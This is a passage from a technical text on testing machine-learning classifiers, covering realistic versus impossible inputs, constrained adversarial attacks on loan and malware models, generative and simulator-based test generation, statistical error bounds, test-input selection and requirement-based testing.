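DeepKNN would probably reject both a frame of random pixels and the 5 on grey paper, although only the 5 can reach the digit reader. Distance from the training data does not show whether an input can occur, so a tester has to examine the process that supplies the model's inputs.

Realism depends on what the model would receive in use, validity on whether a person can confidently label the input, and possibility on the process that feeds the model. The three are easy to confuse because many inputs are unrealistic, invalid and impossible. The edited dog picture from Riccio and Tonella, however, is unrealistic but valid. It would also be impossible if the animal classifier received its pictures from a camera in a forest and nobody could tamper with the files.

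| Input | Realistic? | Valid? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame in which fog hides the animal | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dog with inverted colours | No | Yes | Yes, if somebody holds a print up to the camera |
| A dog in a picture with pixel values such as 130.4 | Yes | Yes | No, the camera stores whole numbers |

A photograph of a dog with a pixel value of 130.4 would look like any other, but the camera could not have produced it because its files hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. A tester can still give the picture to the network, which calculates with fractions. If a test causes an error only by adding 0.4 to many pixels, saving the picture in the camera's format rounds the values back to whole numbers, which removes the change and probably the error too.

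### What rules an input out

Physics excludes some inputs, such as the aircraft standing still at 15,000 ft in the take-off example. Sensors exclude others, such as static, which the digit reader averages into an almost even grey. File formats and encodings add their own limits. Software often uses one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a row of zeros with a single one, so Visa might be (1, 0, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1, 0). A test program that adjusts every number a little can produce (0.6, 0.4, 0). *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

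Logical relations between fields rule out far more inputs. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic, where the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. With 20 connections of 500 bytes each, the total is 10,000 bytes. A test that lowers the bytes per connection to 400 must also lower the total to 8,000 or raise the number of connections to 25.

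Loan records have similar relations. For a loan of L dollars over t months at a monthly interest rate r, the monthly instalment is

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. The 36 instalments total $11,957.04, made up of $10,000 in principal and $1,957.04 in interest. Suppose a test program lowers the stated total to $11,500 because the model then predicts that the borrower will repay. The principal and interest still add up to $11,957.04, so the stated total is wrong by $457.04. Each number is ordinary on its own, so a check on the range of each field would accept the record.

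The program could reach roughly the same total with consistent figures by reducing the loan to $9,618, which would make the instalment $319.46 and the interest about $1,883. Any applicant could produce this second record by asking for less money, so if it changes the model's prediction from "will default" to "will repay", the lender has a reason to investigate.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses three linear and seven non-linear relations between fields for records from Lending Club, a loan platform. It also limits each field to the range of values in the training data. A value outside that range is weaker evidence that a record is impossible than a violation of the instalment formula, because a new applicant could request a larger loan than any in the data.

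### Features that a working program can have

A malware detector's input is usually a summary of a program, whereas a loan model's input is more or less the record itself. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, lists which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, with a 1 for each component present and a 0 for each one absent. An attacker can easily work out which zeros to change to ones to make a malicious app look harmless, but the attacker has to submit an app, and there may be no working app that matches the changed list.

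Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects, such as apps, the *problem space* and the set of feature lists the *feature space*. A function φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z), and in software nobody can generally run φ backwards. A change to the features therefore counts as a realistic attack only if somebody can make a matching change to the object, under four constraints:

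- *Available transformations*: the attacker needs a way to make the change. For example, they might be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- *Preserved semantics*: the altered program must still do what the attacker wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a suite of automated tests.
- *Plausibility*: the program must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
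- *Robustness to preprocessing*: the change must survive any cleaning that happens before classification. One earlier attack added entries to an app's list of permissions, which a filter for unused permissions could strip out again.

Satisfying these constraints usually changes other features too. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ, the altered program T(z) has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

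where η stands for the *side-effect features*. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each component and flags any app with a score above 0. A malicious app scores 1.0, and a component common in harmless apps would subtract 1.2, for a score of −0.2. If the code for that component needs two others, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the working app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. With different weights, the side effects could have helped the attacker.

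Attacks are still possible under these constraints, though they are harder to build. Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, along with everything each piece needed to run. In experiments on a data set of 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and took a few minutes on average to produce an evasive app.

### The assumptions behind "impossible"

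An input is only ever impossible relative to assumptions about equipment, software and people.

| Input | Impossible if | Possible if |
|---|---|---|
| A blank or noisy frame | The camera works | The camera can fail |
| A photograph with a separately chosen value for every pixel | Every image comes through the lens | Somebody can write to the model's input |
| A loan total that does not match its parts | The lender's software calculates the total | A clerk types it in |
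| The features of a program that could not run | The detector extracts them from working files | Another system supplies the list |

Pierazzi and colleagues assume that an attacker can set each pixel of an image independently. That is reasonable for a website that accepts uploaded pictures, but not for the camera in the forest. Riccio and Tonella note that pixel-level changes like DLFuzz's rarely occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions, so they consider such generators more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. A tester who expects cameras to malfunction has a reason to test with corrupted frames even without an attacker, although real faults may look quite different from DLFuzz's output.

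A check in front of the model can also make an input impossible. Anyone can type a wrong total into a web form, but if the form rejects the entry, the model never receives it. The tester should then submit the wrong total to the whole system, as with the take-offs from below sea level.

### Building the rules into the search

Testers who know the rules that a record must follow can generate tests freely and discard those that break a rule, or they can enforce the rules while generating the tests. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small neural network for each of several financial data sets. Their program altered records in ten steps, by no more than 0.1 in each processed feature (for numerical fields, a tenth of a standard deviation). In one version, they discarded the records that broke a rule afterwards. In another, the program repaired the record after every step, for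 instance by recalculating the instalment from the current loan amount, rate and term. The last version also left alone every field that an attacker could not change, such as entries from a credit bureau. The table shows how many altered records changed the network's answer and obeyed all the rules, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
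| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repaired, with only the attacker's fields changed | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A tester who only filtered out impossible loan records would have found almost none left that fooled the network, and might have concluded that the network was safe. But so few were left because the search rarely produced consistent records.

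Restricting the attacker raised the number for loans because more of the altered records obeyed every rule. About 2,830 altered records changed the network's answer in each repaired version, but in the less restricted one only 73% of these obeyed every rule. The repair step for loans mainly corrected the instalment. Leaving the credit bureau's fields alone probably kept the other relations intact, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. For online payments, the same restriction removed nearly all the successful attacks because the network relied heavily on fields that attackers could not change. A record's consistency and an attacker's ability to produce it are therefore separate conditions, and a test needs to state both.

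Other researchers penalise inputs that break the rules. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) include this penalty in the quantity that a gradient-based attack maximises. They also offer a slower search that treats causing misclassification, keeping changes small and obeying the rules as separate goals. As a defence, they added new constraints to the features and found this as effective as retraining the model on adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to cause errors).

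Penalties do not always remove every violation. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) measures violations in loan records by the sum of squares

Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + c₂(x)² + … + c₆(x)²,

where each c is the amount by which the record breaks one relation. Its method produced records that fooled the network as well as earlier methods did and came much closer to satisfying the relations. But a lender's software that checks totals to the cent would reject a total that is wrong by two cents as firmly as one that is wrong by $457.04.

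Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, keep implausible records but count them less. Each data set has a threshold T for how far an altered record may lie from the original. A record within the threshold counts fully. If it exceeds the threshold by x, its weight is

1 − 0.9x/T for x up to T,

so an excess of half the threshold gives a weight of 0.55 and an excess equal to the threshold gives 0.1. Beyond that, the weight falls more slowly towards zero. Invalid category codes, such as two ones in the same row, increase the distance further, but only for records already beyond the threshold. A slightly altered record with an impossible code could therefore keep its full weight. So could the loan with the wrong total, because the tool's checks for invalid records concern only category codes.

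All these methods need somebody to write the rules down. When nobody has, *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) offers a procedure for learning them from data. Learning rules this way carries the same risk as taking limits from the training data, because a relation that holds in every past loan may reflect only the lender's habits. Researchers still publish tests without such rules. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), for example, describes its own attacks as "stylised approximations" of manipulation and calls for future attacks that respect the meaning of each field.

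### Searching inside a generative model

There is no list of rules for what a photograph may contain, so test generators for images need another way to keep their outputs realistic. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) presents Sinvad, which Riccio and Tonella included in their comparison of generators. Sinvad searches the latent space of a VAE trained on realistic images, since the decoder should turn most points in that space into realistic images.

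To find a digit that a classifier gets wrong, Sinvad first encodes a real digit i₀ as a list of 400 numbers. It adds random noise to make a population of similar lists, decodes each one into an image i and gives it the score

f(i) = ∞ if the classifier's answer has not changed, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise,

where E is the encoder. Low scores are better, so the search favours images that change the answer while staying close to the original. Sinvad combines and alters the best lists, then repeats the process. The results lie near the boundary between two of the classifier's classes.

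Kang and colleagues tested the realism of these images indirectly. They took 100 real digits and 100 real handwritten letters. From each one, Sinvad and two methods that alter pixels directly produced an image near the boundary between the same two classes. About 300 people per data set then rated, from 1 to 5, how much an image resembled each of the two classes. The confusion score was

5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|.

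A clear 7 might get a 5 for "7" and a 1 for "9", for a confusion score of 1. An image that gets a 3 for both has the maximum confusion score of 5. Sinvad's image was the most confusing of the four (the original and the three altered versions) in 55% of digit cases and 58% of letter cases.

The reasoning behind this measure is that a search over raw pixels can fool a classifier with noise that people ignore, whereas a search confined to realistic images has to produce a shape that really lies between two classes. That is plausible, but confusion is not the same as realism. To check that the images were not meaningless, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings. The sum averaged 6.12 for Sinvad's digits, 6.15 and 6.24 for the two pixel-based methods, and 6.24 for real digits, so the pixel-based images were just as acceptable by that measure. An image that people rate equally as a 7 and a 9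 is also invalid, like the shape between 4 and 9 in the digit reader example. A tester can use it to locate the classifier's boundary, but not to determine whether the classifier makes errors.

Sinvad can be useful without labels for individual images. Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between pairs of classes, then counted how often Sinvad moved an image from one class to the other. For digits, when at most 10% of the labels were swapped, this success rate had a correlation of 0.877 with the share of swapped labels, compared with 0.525 for the error rate on ordinary test images.

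The generative model also limits what the search can find. If a set of face photographs contains few people from some ethnic group, a VAE trained on it will rarely produce such faces, and Kang and colleagues warn that Sinvad may therefore miss unfairness towards that group. A VAE can also lose detail when it encodes and decodes an image. A classifier for ten classes of small photographs was right on 67.4% of the originals, but on only 59.5% of the versions reconstructed by an advanced VAE and 32.6% of those reconstructed by a simple one.

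### Simulators

A simulator computes what a camera would record from a description of a scene, including the positions of the vehicles, the weather and the time of day, so a simulated car floats above the road only if somebody places it there. Testers can stage a collision without endangering anybody, and they know the right answer because they placed the objects.

Simulated images may differ from real ones in texture, lighting, lens dirt or sensor noise, so even a possible scene can produce an image that no camera would record. This *simulation gap* can lead testers to underestimate or overestimate a network's accuracy on real images. The network may miss a simulated pedestrian because the skin and clothes look artificial, or it may find one easily because the simulated street lacks the clutter of a real one. To measure the gap, testers can stage some of the same scenes on a test track and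 compare the network's errors on the real and simulated images.

The gap between simulated and real inputs matters less when the network takes a few measured quantities instead of images, as VerticalCAS does. A simulator for that system needs no artificial textures, though it can still model pilots' behaviour incorrectly.

### Whether to test with unrealistic inputs at all

Kang and colleagues argue that the purpose of testing is to find realistic situations in which a system fails. They consider the constructed noise in adversarial images unlikely to appear in practice, and say that developers often don't know how to fix the errors it causes. Zeng and colleagues' results for simulated card payments support this objection. Their score measured how well the network ranked fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, with 1 being perfect. An unrestricted attack lowered the score from 0.626 to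 0.005, but none of the successful alterations obeyed the rules. When the attack had to obey them and could change only fields the attacker controlled, the score was 0.501, so a bank that acted on the first result would have spent money to fix a much smaller weakness than it expected.

The loan results in the same study support the other side. Both the unrestricted and the restricted attack lowered the score from 0.308 to 0.105, so the easier, unrealistic test gave an accurate warning. However, a tester who has run only the unrestricted attack cannot tell whether its warning is accurate.

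Unrealistic tests can also help rule out realistic attacks. According to a theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues, a working program can evade the detector only if some change to the feature list, within the feature-level rules, also evades it. Proving that no such change exists therefore proves that no such program exists, without anyone having to try building one. An attack that searches for such a change and fails to find one doesn't prove this.

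Testing with unrealistic inputs also protects against mistaken assumptions about what a model will receive. A tester who uses only inputs that a working camera can produce won't learn how the model behaves when the camera breaks or an intruder gains access to the model's input.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

The most practical argument for unrealistic inputs is that they are faster to generate. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack on the same task. For Windows malware, a realistic example took 45.3 seconds on average and an unrealistic one 0.002 seconds. At those rates, generating 1,500 examples would take about 19 hours with the realistic attack and 3 seconds with the unrealistic one. The researchers therefore asked whether training a model on fast, unrealistic attacks would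 protect it against realistic ones.

The study covered three tasks. For text classification, the unrealistic attack replaced characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts features in the direction that most increases the model's error. The realistic one, FENCE, kept related features consistent. For malware, the unrealistic attack was again PGD, and the realistic one, AIMED, altered program files and ran them to check that they still worked. The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

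| Task and data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Text, news | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

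Training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection to botnet detectors, partial protection to text models and almost none to malware detectors. Using more unrealistic examples did not help. Even with four times as many, the text models were less protected than those trained on realistic examples, and increasing the number from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for the malware detectors.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the attacks changed the inputs. They measured how closely the directions of two attacks' changes matched, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The averages were 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware, where the realistic attack also moved the inputs much further. In the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent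 from port 443. This explanation fits the results, but three tasks are too few to show that it holds generally.

PGD's failure in the malware experiment may be partly due to how it was applied. The detector was a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which PGD cannot attack directly, so the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network and used those examples to retrain the forest. But they also tried MoEvA2, a genetic search that needs no gradients. All of its examples obeyed the known rules for the features, and training on them still left accuracy at 75.75%. Obeying those rules was not enough here, which is consistent with the distinction Pierazzi and colleagues draw between feature lists and working programs.

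The botnet figures also need some caution because they count only malicious traffic. A detector that raised more alarms on all traffic would score higher too, and AUROC, the study's measure of ordinary performance, wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. PGD training reduced AUROC less than realistic training did. On the Virut data, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE.

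What counts as realistic in the text task is debatable. A spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful character attacks but only 7.31% of TextFooler's, which supports the researchers' labels if such a checker runs before the classifier. Without a checker, the labels are harder to defend, because typing errors are common in film reviews and few people would write "faintly executed comedy", the study's example of a TextFooler attack.

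### Guarantees that count impossible inputs

Some tools try to prove that a model is robust, instead of searching for failures. For a given input v, they try to prove that every input x within a distance ε receives the same answer:

for every x, if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = κ(v),

where κ is the classifier. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out that tools based on automated reasoning treat every x in the input space as something that could occur. If the rules for possible inputs are available, the tool can check only those x that satisfy them. A third option is to draw x from an estimated distribution, but sampling of this kind gives only probabilistic guarantees.

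A proof that covers every input also covers the possible ones, so including impossible inputs never makes the guarantee false. However, it can prevent the tool from giving a guarantee. For example, if the only nearby loan record that changes the model's answer has a total that doesn't match its parts, the tool will report that the model is not robust there, even though no consistent record within that distance changes the answer.

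The effect is larger for *global* robustness, which requires that no two inputs within ε of each other anywhere in the input space receive different answers. One of Izza and Marques-Silva's examples is a classifier with a single numerical input, which returns class 1 when

0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

or when x is at least about 0.695. If x can be any number, there are always two inputs on either side of 0.695 that are as close together as one likes, so the classifier is not globally robust for any ε above zero. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness in this sense are futile, but they assume throughout that every input is possible.

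Suppose instead that the equipment can only return values up to 0.4 or from 0.7 upwards. Any two possible inputs within 0.2 of each other are then on the same side of 0.695 and get the same class, so the same classifier is globally robust for ε = 0.2. This guarantee holds only while the equipment returns no values between 0.4 and 0.7. If a fault lets it return 0.69, a change of 0.01 is enough to switch the class.

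## Functional testing on the inputs a model is meant for

Without a proof that a model behaves correctly, testers have to run it on examples whose right answers they know. They have to decide which inputs functional testing covers before they can say how well the model does its task.

### The training distribution or the intended domain

One view limits functional testing to new inputs from the training distribution. *RBT4DNN*, for example, calls for test inputs from this distribution, arguing that others can give misleading results. Another view extends functional testing to the whole intended domain, including parts missing from the training data. EASA, for example, expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain.

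Ghamizi and colleagues call what the two views measure *correctness*, which is satisfactory behaviour on unseen inputs with the same distribution as the training data, and *generalization*, which is performance on a slightly different distribution. They class both as functional properties because testers assess them by comparing the model's answers with the expected ones.

Suppose a company says its road-sign reader works on Norwegian roads all year, but it took all its training photographs in summer. A photograph of a 50 km/h sign on a snowy verge is out-of-distribution for this reader, but it can certainly occur, it lies in the intended domain, and the correct answer is still 50. A tester who follows the narrower view would leave it out, so the reader could pass with 99% accuracy on summer photographs and still misread signs in winter. On the wider view, those misreadings are functional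 failures, because the company said the reader would work all year.

Tests should count every input in the declared domain, including those that don't resemble the training data. Failures on snow are weak evidence about how well the network learned from its training data, but this affects the remedy rather than the scope of testing. If the sign reader fails on summer signs, the engineers should examine the network and its training. If it fails only on snow, they need winter photographs, or they have to withdraw winter from the declaration. Testers can distinguish these cases by recording whether each input resembles the training data.

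If snow covers the whole face of a sign, nobody could read the speed limit from the photograph, so the tester has to check that the network reports the sign as unreadable instead of outputting a speed limit.

Published work on testing methods has paid little attention to generalization. Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers published in leading software engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. Nine used their methods to improve a model's correctness or robustness, but none assessed whether the generated tests improved its generalization.

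### From a declared domain to an error bound

Conventional testers usually aim to fix every error they find, but Ghamizi and colleagues argue that errors in a trained model are tolerable as long as their share stays within a statistical limit. A functional test should therefore estimate the error rate and how far the true rate could be from that estimate.

The tester starts from the declared domain and draws inputs at random from those the model receives in use. If the model is not yet in use, the tester can instead draw from recordings made under the same conditions. For the road-sign reader, this means recordings from every season. People then label the inputs without seeing the model's answers, and the tester counts the errors and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in use.

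The calculation is the one that showed how digits on grey paper could be missing from MNIST by chance. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 tests without an error,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such test runs would have produced at least one error. For large n, the bound is approximately 3/n. A single error among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

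Labeling time grows quickly as the bound gets stricter. To support a bound of one error in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without an error. At ten seconds per label, one person can label 3,000 images in a little over eight hours, but 3 million would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 frames come from a dashboard video that passes only 30 signs, they are closer to 30 tests, for which the bound is about 9.5%. The model must stay fixed as well. If engineers retrain it on the errors and rerun the same images, an error-free result no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the model to those images. Ghamizi and colleagues' workflow therefore includes a separate test set that matches the conditions of deployment and is not used to find or repair errors.

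A bound for the whole sample does not apply to each condition within it. If 150 of the 3,000 images show signs at night and the model reads them all correctly, the bound for night images is about 2%. If only three images show a sign half covered by snow, three correct answers give a bound of 63%, which is too loose to be of much use.

### How often each condition occurs in use

The share of night images in the test matters too. Suppose the road-sign reader is right on 99% of images by day and 90% by night. If 5% of the test images come from night driving, its measured accuracy is

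0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 90% = 98.55%.

If 30% of the images in use come from night driving, its accuracy there is

0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 90% = 96.3%.

The same reader makes 14.5 errors per 1,000 images in the test and 37 in use. The correct weights come from the operational profile.

A tester who has recorded the results for day and night separately can apply these weights without running new tests. The estimate may still be imprecise, because a test set of 1,000 images with 5% from night driving contains only 50 night images. If the model gets 45 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its night accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%. Even if the daytime figure were exact, accuracy in use could lie between about 93% and 98%. Testing 500 day images and 500 night images, then weighting the results 70 to 30, would narrow the night interval to about three percentage points either side of the estimate.

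The profile can also differ between users or change over time. A haulage firm that drives mostly at night will see more errors than a school bus service with the same reader. If the makers publish the accuracy for each condition, each user can weight those figures by how often they encounter each condition.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* reports that a detector of malicious Android apps was 99.23% accurate on its original test set, in which harmless apps far outnumbered malicious ones. When the researchers resampled the apps so that 80% were malicious, accuracy fell to 97.84%, nearly tripling the error rate. Changing the mix can also raise accuracy. A digit classifier's accuracy rose from 98.68% to 98.97% when about a third of the test digits were zeros.

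### Results that should not share an average

Weighting makes sense for day and night because both occur in use. It gives a misleading result when a test set mixes intended inputs with impossible ones. Suppose a model is right on 97% of 900 intended inputs and behaves acceptably, by rejecting the input, on 20% of 100 impossible ones. The average is

(873 + 20) / 1,000 = 89.3%,

which describes neither group. In the operational profile, impossible inputs have a weight of zero, so the model's accuracy in use is 97%.

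The average can also favor the model that does worse on the intended inputs. Another model that scores 92% on the intended inputs and 80% on the impossible ones averages (828 + 80) / 1,000 = 90.8%. This is higher than the first model's average, even though it makes 72 errors on the intended inputs and the first model makes 27.

The same thing happens when testers pool ordinary inputs with deliberately altered ones. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, one digit test set was half ordinary images and half images altered to cause errors. The classifier's accuracy on the mixture was 50.06%. If it did as well on the ordinary half as on the full original test set (98.68%), its accuracy on the altered half was about 1.4%. Someone who read only the pooled figure might think the classifier was unreliable on ordinary digits.

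### Choosing which inputs to label

Because labels are expensive, testers often let a program choose which inputs to label. The same 2026 study compared 15 ways of choosing, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. It used images, film reviews and Android apps, both in the original test sets and in sets where half the inputs came from a shifted distribution. The study measured how many errors each method found, how well the selected inputs indicated the model's accuracy on the whole set, and how much retraining on them helped.

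Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was the best method for finding errors in classifiers but the worst for estimating their accuracy. It picks inputs that activate the network differently from the training data. On average across 22 classification settings, it selected 125 inputs and found 105 errors among them, but the accuracy estimated from those inputs was off by 73 percentage points. Random selection had the smallest estimation error, at about 2 points.

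These results follow from how each method selects inputs. For the digit classifier with 98.68% accuracy, random selection found one error on average, while DSA found about 60. A tester who treated the DSA inputs as a fair sample would have estimated the classifier's accuracy at about 48%. The error bound in the previous example requires random selection for the same reason.

Overall, four methods designed to estimate accuracy did no better than random selection. One of them, DeepEST, had an average error of 22.7 points on classification. A digit classifier with a true error rate of 5.1% misclassified about 30% of the inputs DeepEST selected, and the study's estimate was off by about 25 points. A tester would get roughly the same error by treating the selected inputs as a plain random sample. A tester who knows each input's chance of selection can correct for this by giving less weight to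 inputs that were more likely to be chosen, so the error may be due more to the calculation than to DeepEST's choice of inputs.

A high error count can also come from one repeated fault. The researchers grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as a separate fault. On one film-review classifier, DSA found 123 errors in 2 clusters, while random selection found about 21 errors in 4. A method that combines uncertain ordinary inputs with random shifted ones found about 35 errors in 7 or 8 clusters. Retraining on examples from one cluster mostly fixed errors in that cluster. This supports treating clusters as faults, although the researchers checked only three clusters per data set.

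The methods ranked largely the same when the researchers mixed shifted inputs into the test sets, but the mixture affects which errors a tester finds. In the digit set with deliberately altered images, the model misclassified every input that DSA selected. The ordinary half probably contained only about 66 misclassified images, so at least 134 of the 200 inputs in the largest selection must have been altered. A tester who wants functional failures should therefore remove inputs outside the intended domain before selecting.

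Newer methods also aim to find errors early. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, rank inputs by ambiguity and atypicality. An input is *ambiguous* if it lies close to examples of more than one class, and *atypical* if it lies far from the training examples of its predicted class. A network can misclassify an atypical input with high confidence even when the input is far from any class boundary, and ranking by ambiguity alone would miss that error. In their own evaluation against 23 other methods, the combined ranking was best in 14 of 18 cases. Like DSA, it produces a sample that is unrepresentative by design.

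### Failures that an average hides

Accuracy can hide a serious failure even when it is estimated perfectly. If one kind of input makes up 0.2% of use and a model gets every instance wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy also counts every error equally, whether a driving system brakes needlessly or accelerates towards the car in front.

Requirement-based tests address this by checking one requirement at a time. In *RBT4DNN*, each requirement pairs a precondition on the input with a *postcondition*, which limits the acceptable answers. One driving requirement, based on a rule in Virginia's driving code against following too closely, is that the network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The researchers wanted every violation of the requirement to also violate the law, so they chose a short distance and did not require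 the car to brake. The requirement does not fully meet this aim at low speeds, because a two-second gap, the shortest in the guidance they cite, is 10 metres at 18 km/h. A car in slower traffic could violate the requirement while keeping a two-second gap.

The method turns a requirement into tests in three steps:

1. A program labels the training images with the features that the requirements mention. For digits, it measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes, it works out which vehicles and lanes are where, and for faces and animals, a second model answers yes-or-no questions about each picture.
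2. The researchers select the training images that satisfy one precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text. They do this separately for each requirement.
3. They prompt the tuned generator with the precondition, run the network on the new images and check its answers against the postcondition.

The postcondition is the test oracle, so nobody has to label each new image. Without fine-tuning, Flux produced driving scenes with the camera at the wrong height or cars facing the wrong way.

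The main study covered 19 requirements for digits, faces and simulated driving. According to classifiers trained to recognise each feature, 91.9% of the generated images matched their preconditions. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. A digit classifier with 99.49% accuracy on ordinary test images failed more than a tenth of the tests with very thick 7s but passed 97% of the tests for the other five digit requirements. These requirements use pairs of features that appear together in fewer than 1% of the images, so the ordinary test set contained few such 7s.

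Some tests failed because of problems with the requirement or the generator instead of the network. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, but the lights in the failing images were far down the road. The researchers suggest that a developer might limit this requirement to lights within 25 metres. Another requirement said that the network should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failing images that the researchers inspected showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. After they retrained the generator without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that image did not satisfy the precondition either.

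The researchers calculated the study's false positive rates, which are all below 11.5%, as a share of all tests rather than of failures. The rate for the green-light requirement was 11.3%, even though every failure they inspected was false. A developer deciding whether to investigate a failure needs to know what share of failures are real. That share was zero in the green-light sample but high for most of the other requirements the researchers checked by hand.

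A further study tested three ImageNet classifiers against deliberately weak requirements. For example, an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs had to receive any one of 59 bird labels. The classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for each requirement. They did worst on insects. Many of the pictures that all three failed on showed an insect on a large flower, and the classifiers labelled them as a daisy or a cardoon. Developers have to decide whether such a label is an error. One classifier also tended to label insects as ticks, which have eight legs, and this pattern would be hard to see in an overall accuracy figure.

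A requirement-based test gives developers a named condition to investigate, and for critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices, they must be able to trace tests to requirements. But passing these tests is necessary, not sufficient, for correct behaviour. For example, a car that never moves would satisfy the requirement not to accelerate towards the vehicle in front. The pass rate also doesn't measure how often the model will be wrong in use, because the generated images are not a random sample of the inputs it will receive.

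### Measuring the variety of a test set

Requirements cover only the conditions someone thought to write down. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) measures how many combinations of learned features a test set contains, without anyone having to name the features.

Their method first removes out-of-distribution inputs, then uses a VAE to encode each remaining test as a short list of numbers. It ignores positions in the list that carry almost no information about the images, along with any lists that would be very improbable under the VAE's bell-shaped distribution. In most of the experiments, it divides the range of each remaining number into 20 intervals of equal probability. A feature combination is a choice of three positions in the list and one interval for each, and

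coverage = (combinations found in the tests) / (all feasible combinations).

A list of six numbers has 20 possible sets of three positions, and each set has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals, so there are 160,000 combinations before the program excludes the infeasible ones. One VAE for CIFAR-10 used 63 numbers. Covering every combination of all 63 would take about 20⁶³ ≈ 10⁸² tests, so the method considers only three at a time.

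Dola and colleagues checked whether the measure responds more to a test set's variety than to its size, using simple drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts with known sizes, angles and positions. In one comparison, a test set with two of the six drawing sizes covered about 61% of the combinations. Adding about 12,000 drawings of a third size raised this to 71%, while adding about 221,000 more drawings of the original two sizes raised it to only 63%. Overall, the more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. It did not do so reliably for angles, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

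Feature coverage also revealed a gap that *mutation testing* missed. Mutation testing deliberately introduces faults when training copies of a network, then counts how many of the faulty copies the tests expose. A test set with only left-leaning digits exposed every faulty copy, as did the full test set, but its feature coverage was 36%, compared with 59% for the full set.

Dola and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of errors found. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built each test set by adding inputs to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall. The number of tests would have correlated with errors almost as strongly. The error count kept rising as the tests reached new intervals, which suggests that errors were spread across the learned features.

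Coverage percentages depend on the VAE, so they are comparable only when computed with the same VAE. Removing out-of-distribution inputs took more than 99% of the running time, or over two hours for 10,000 digit images. A faster filter cut the total running time for CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes, but it is generally less accurate.

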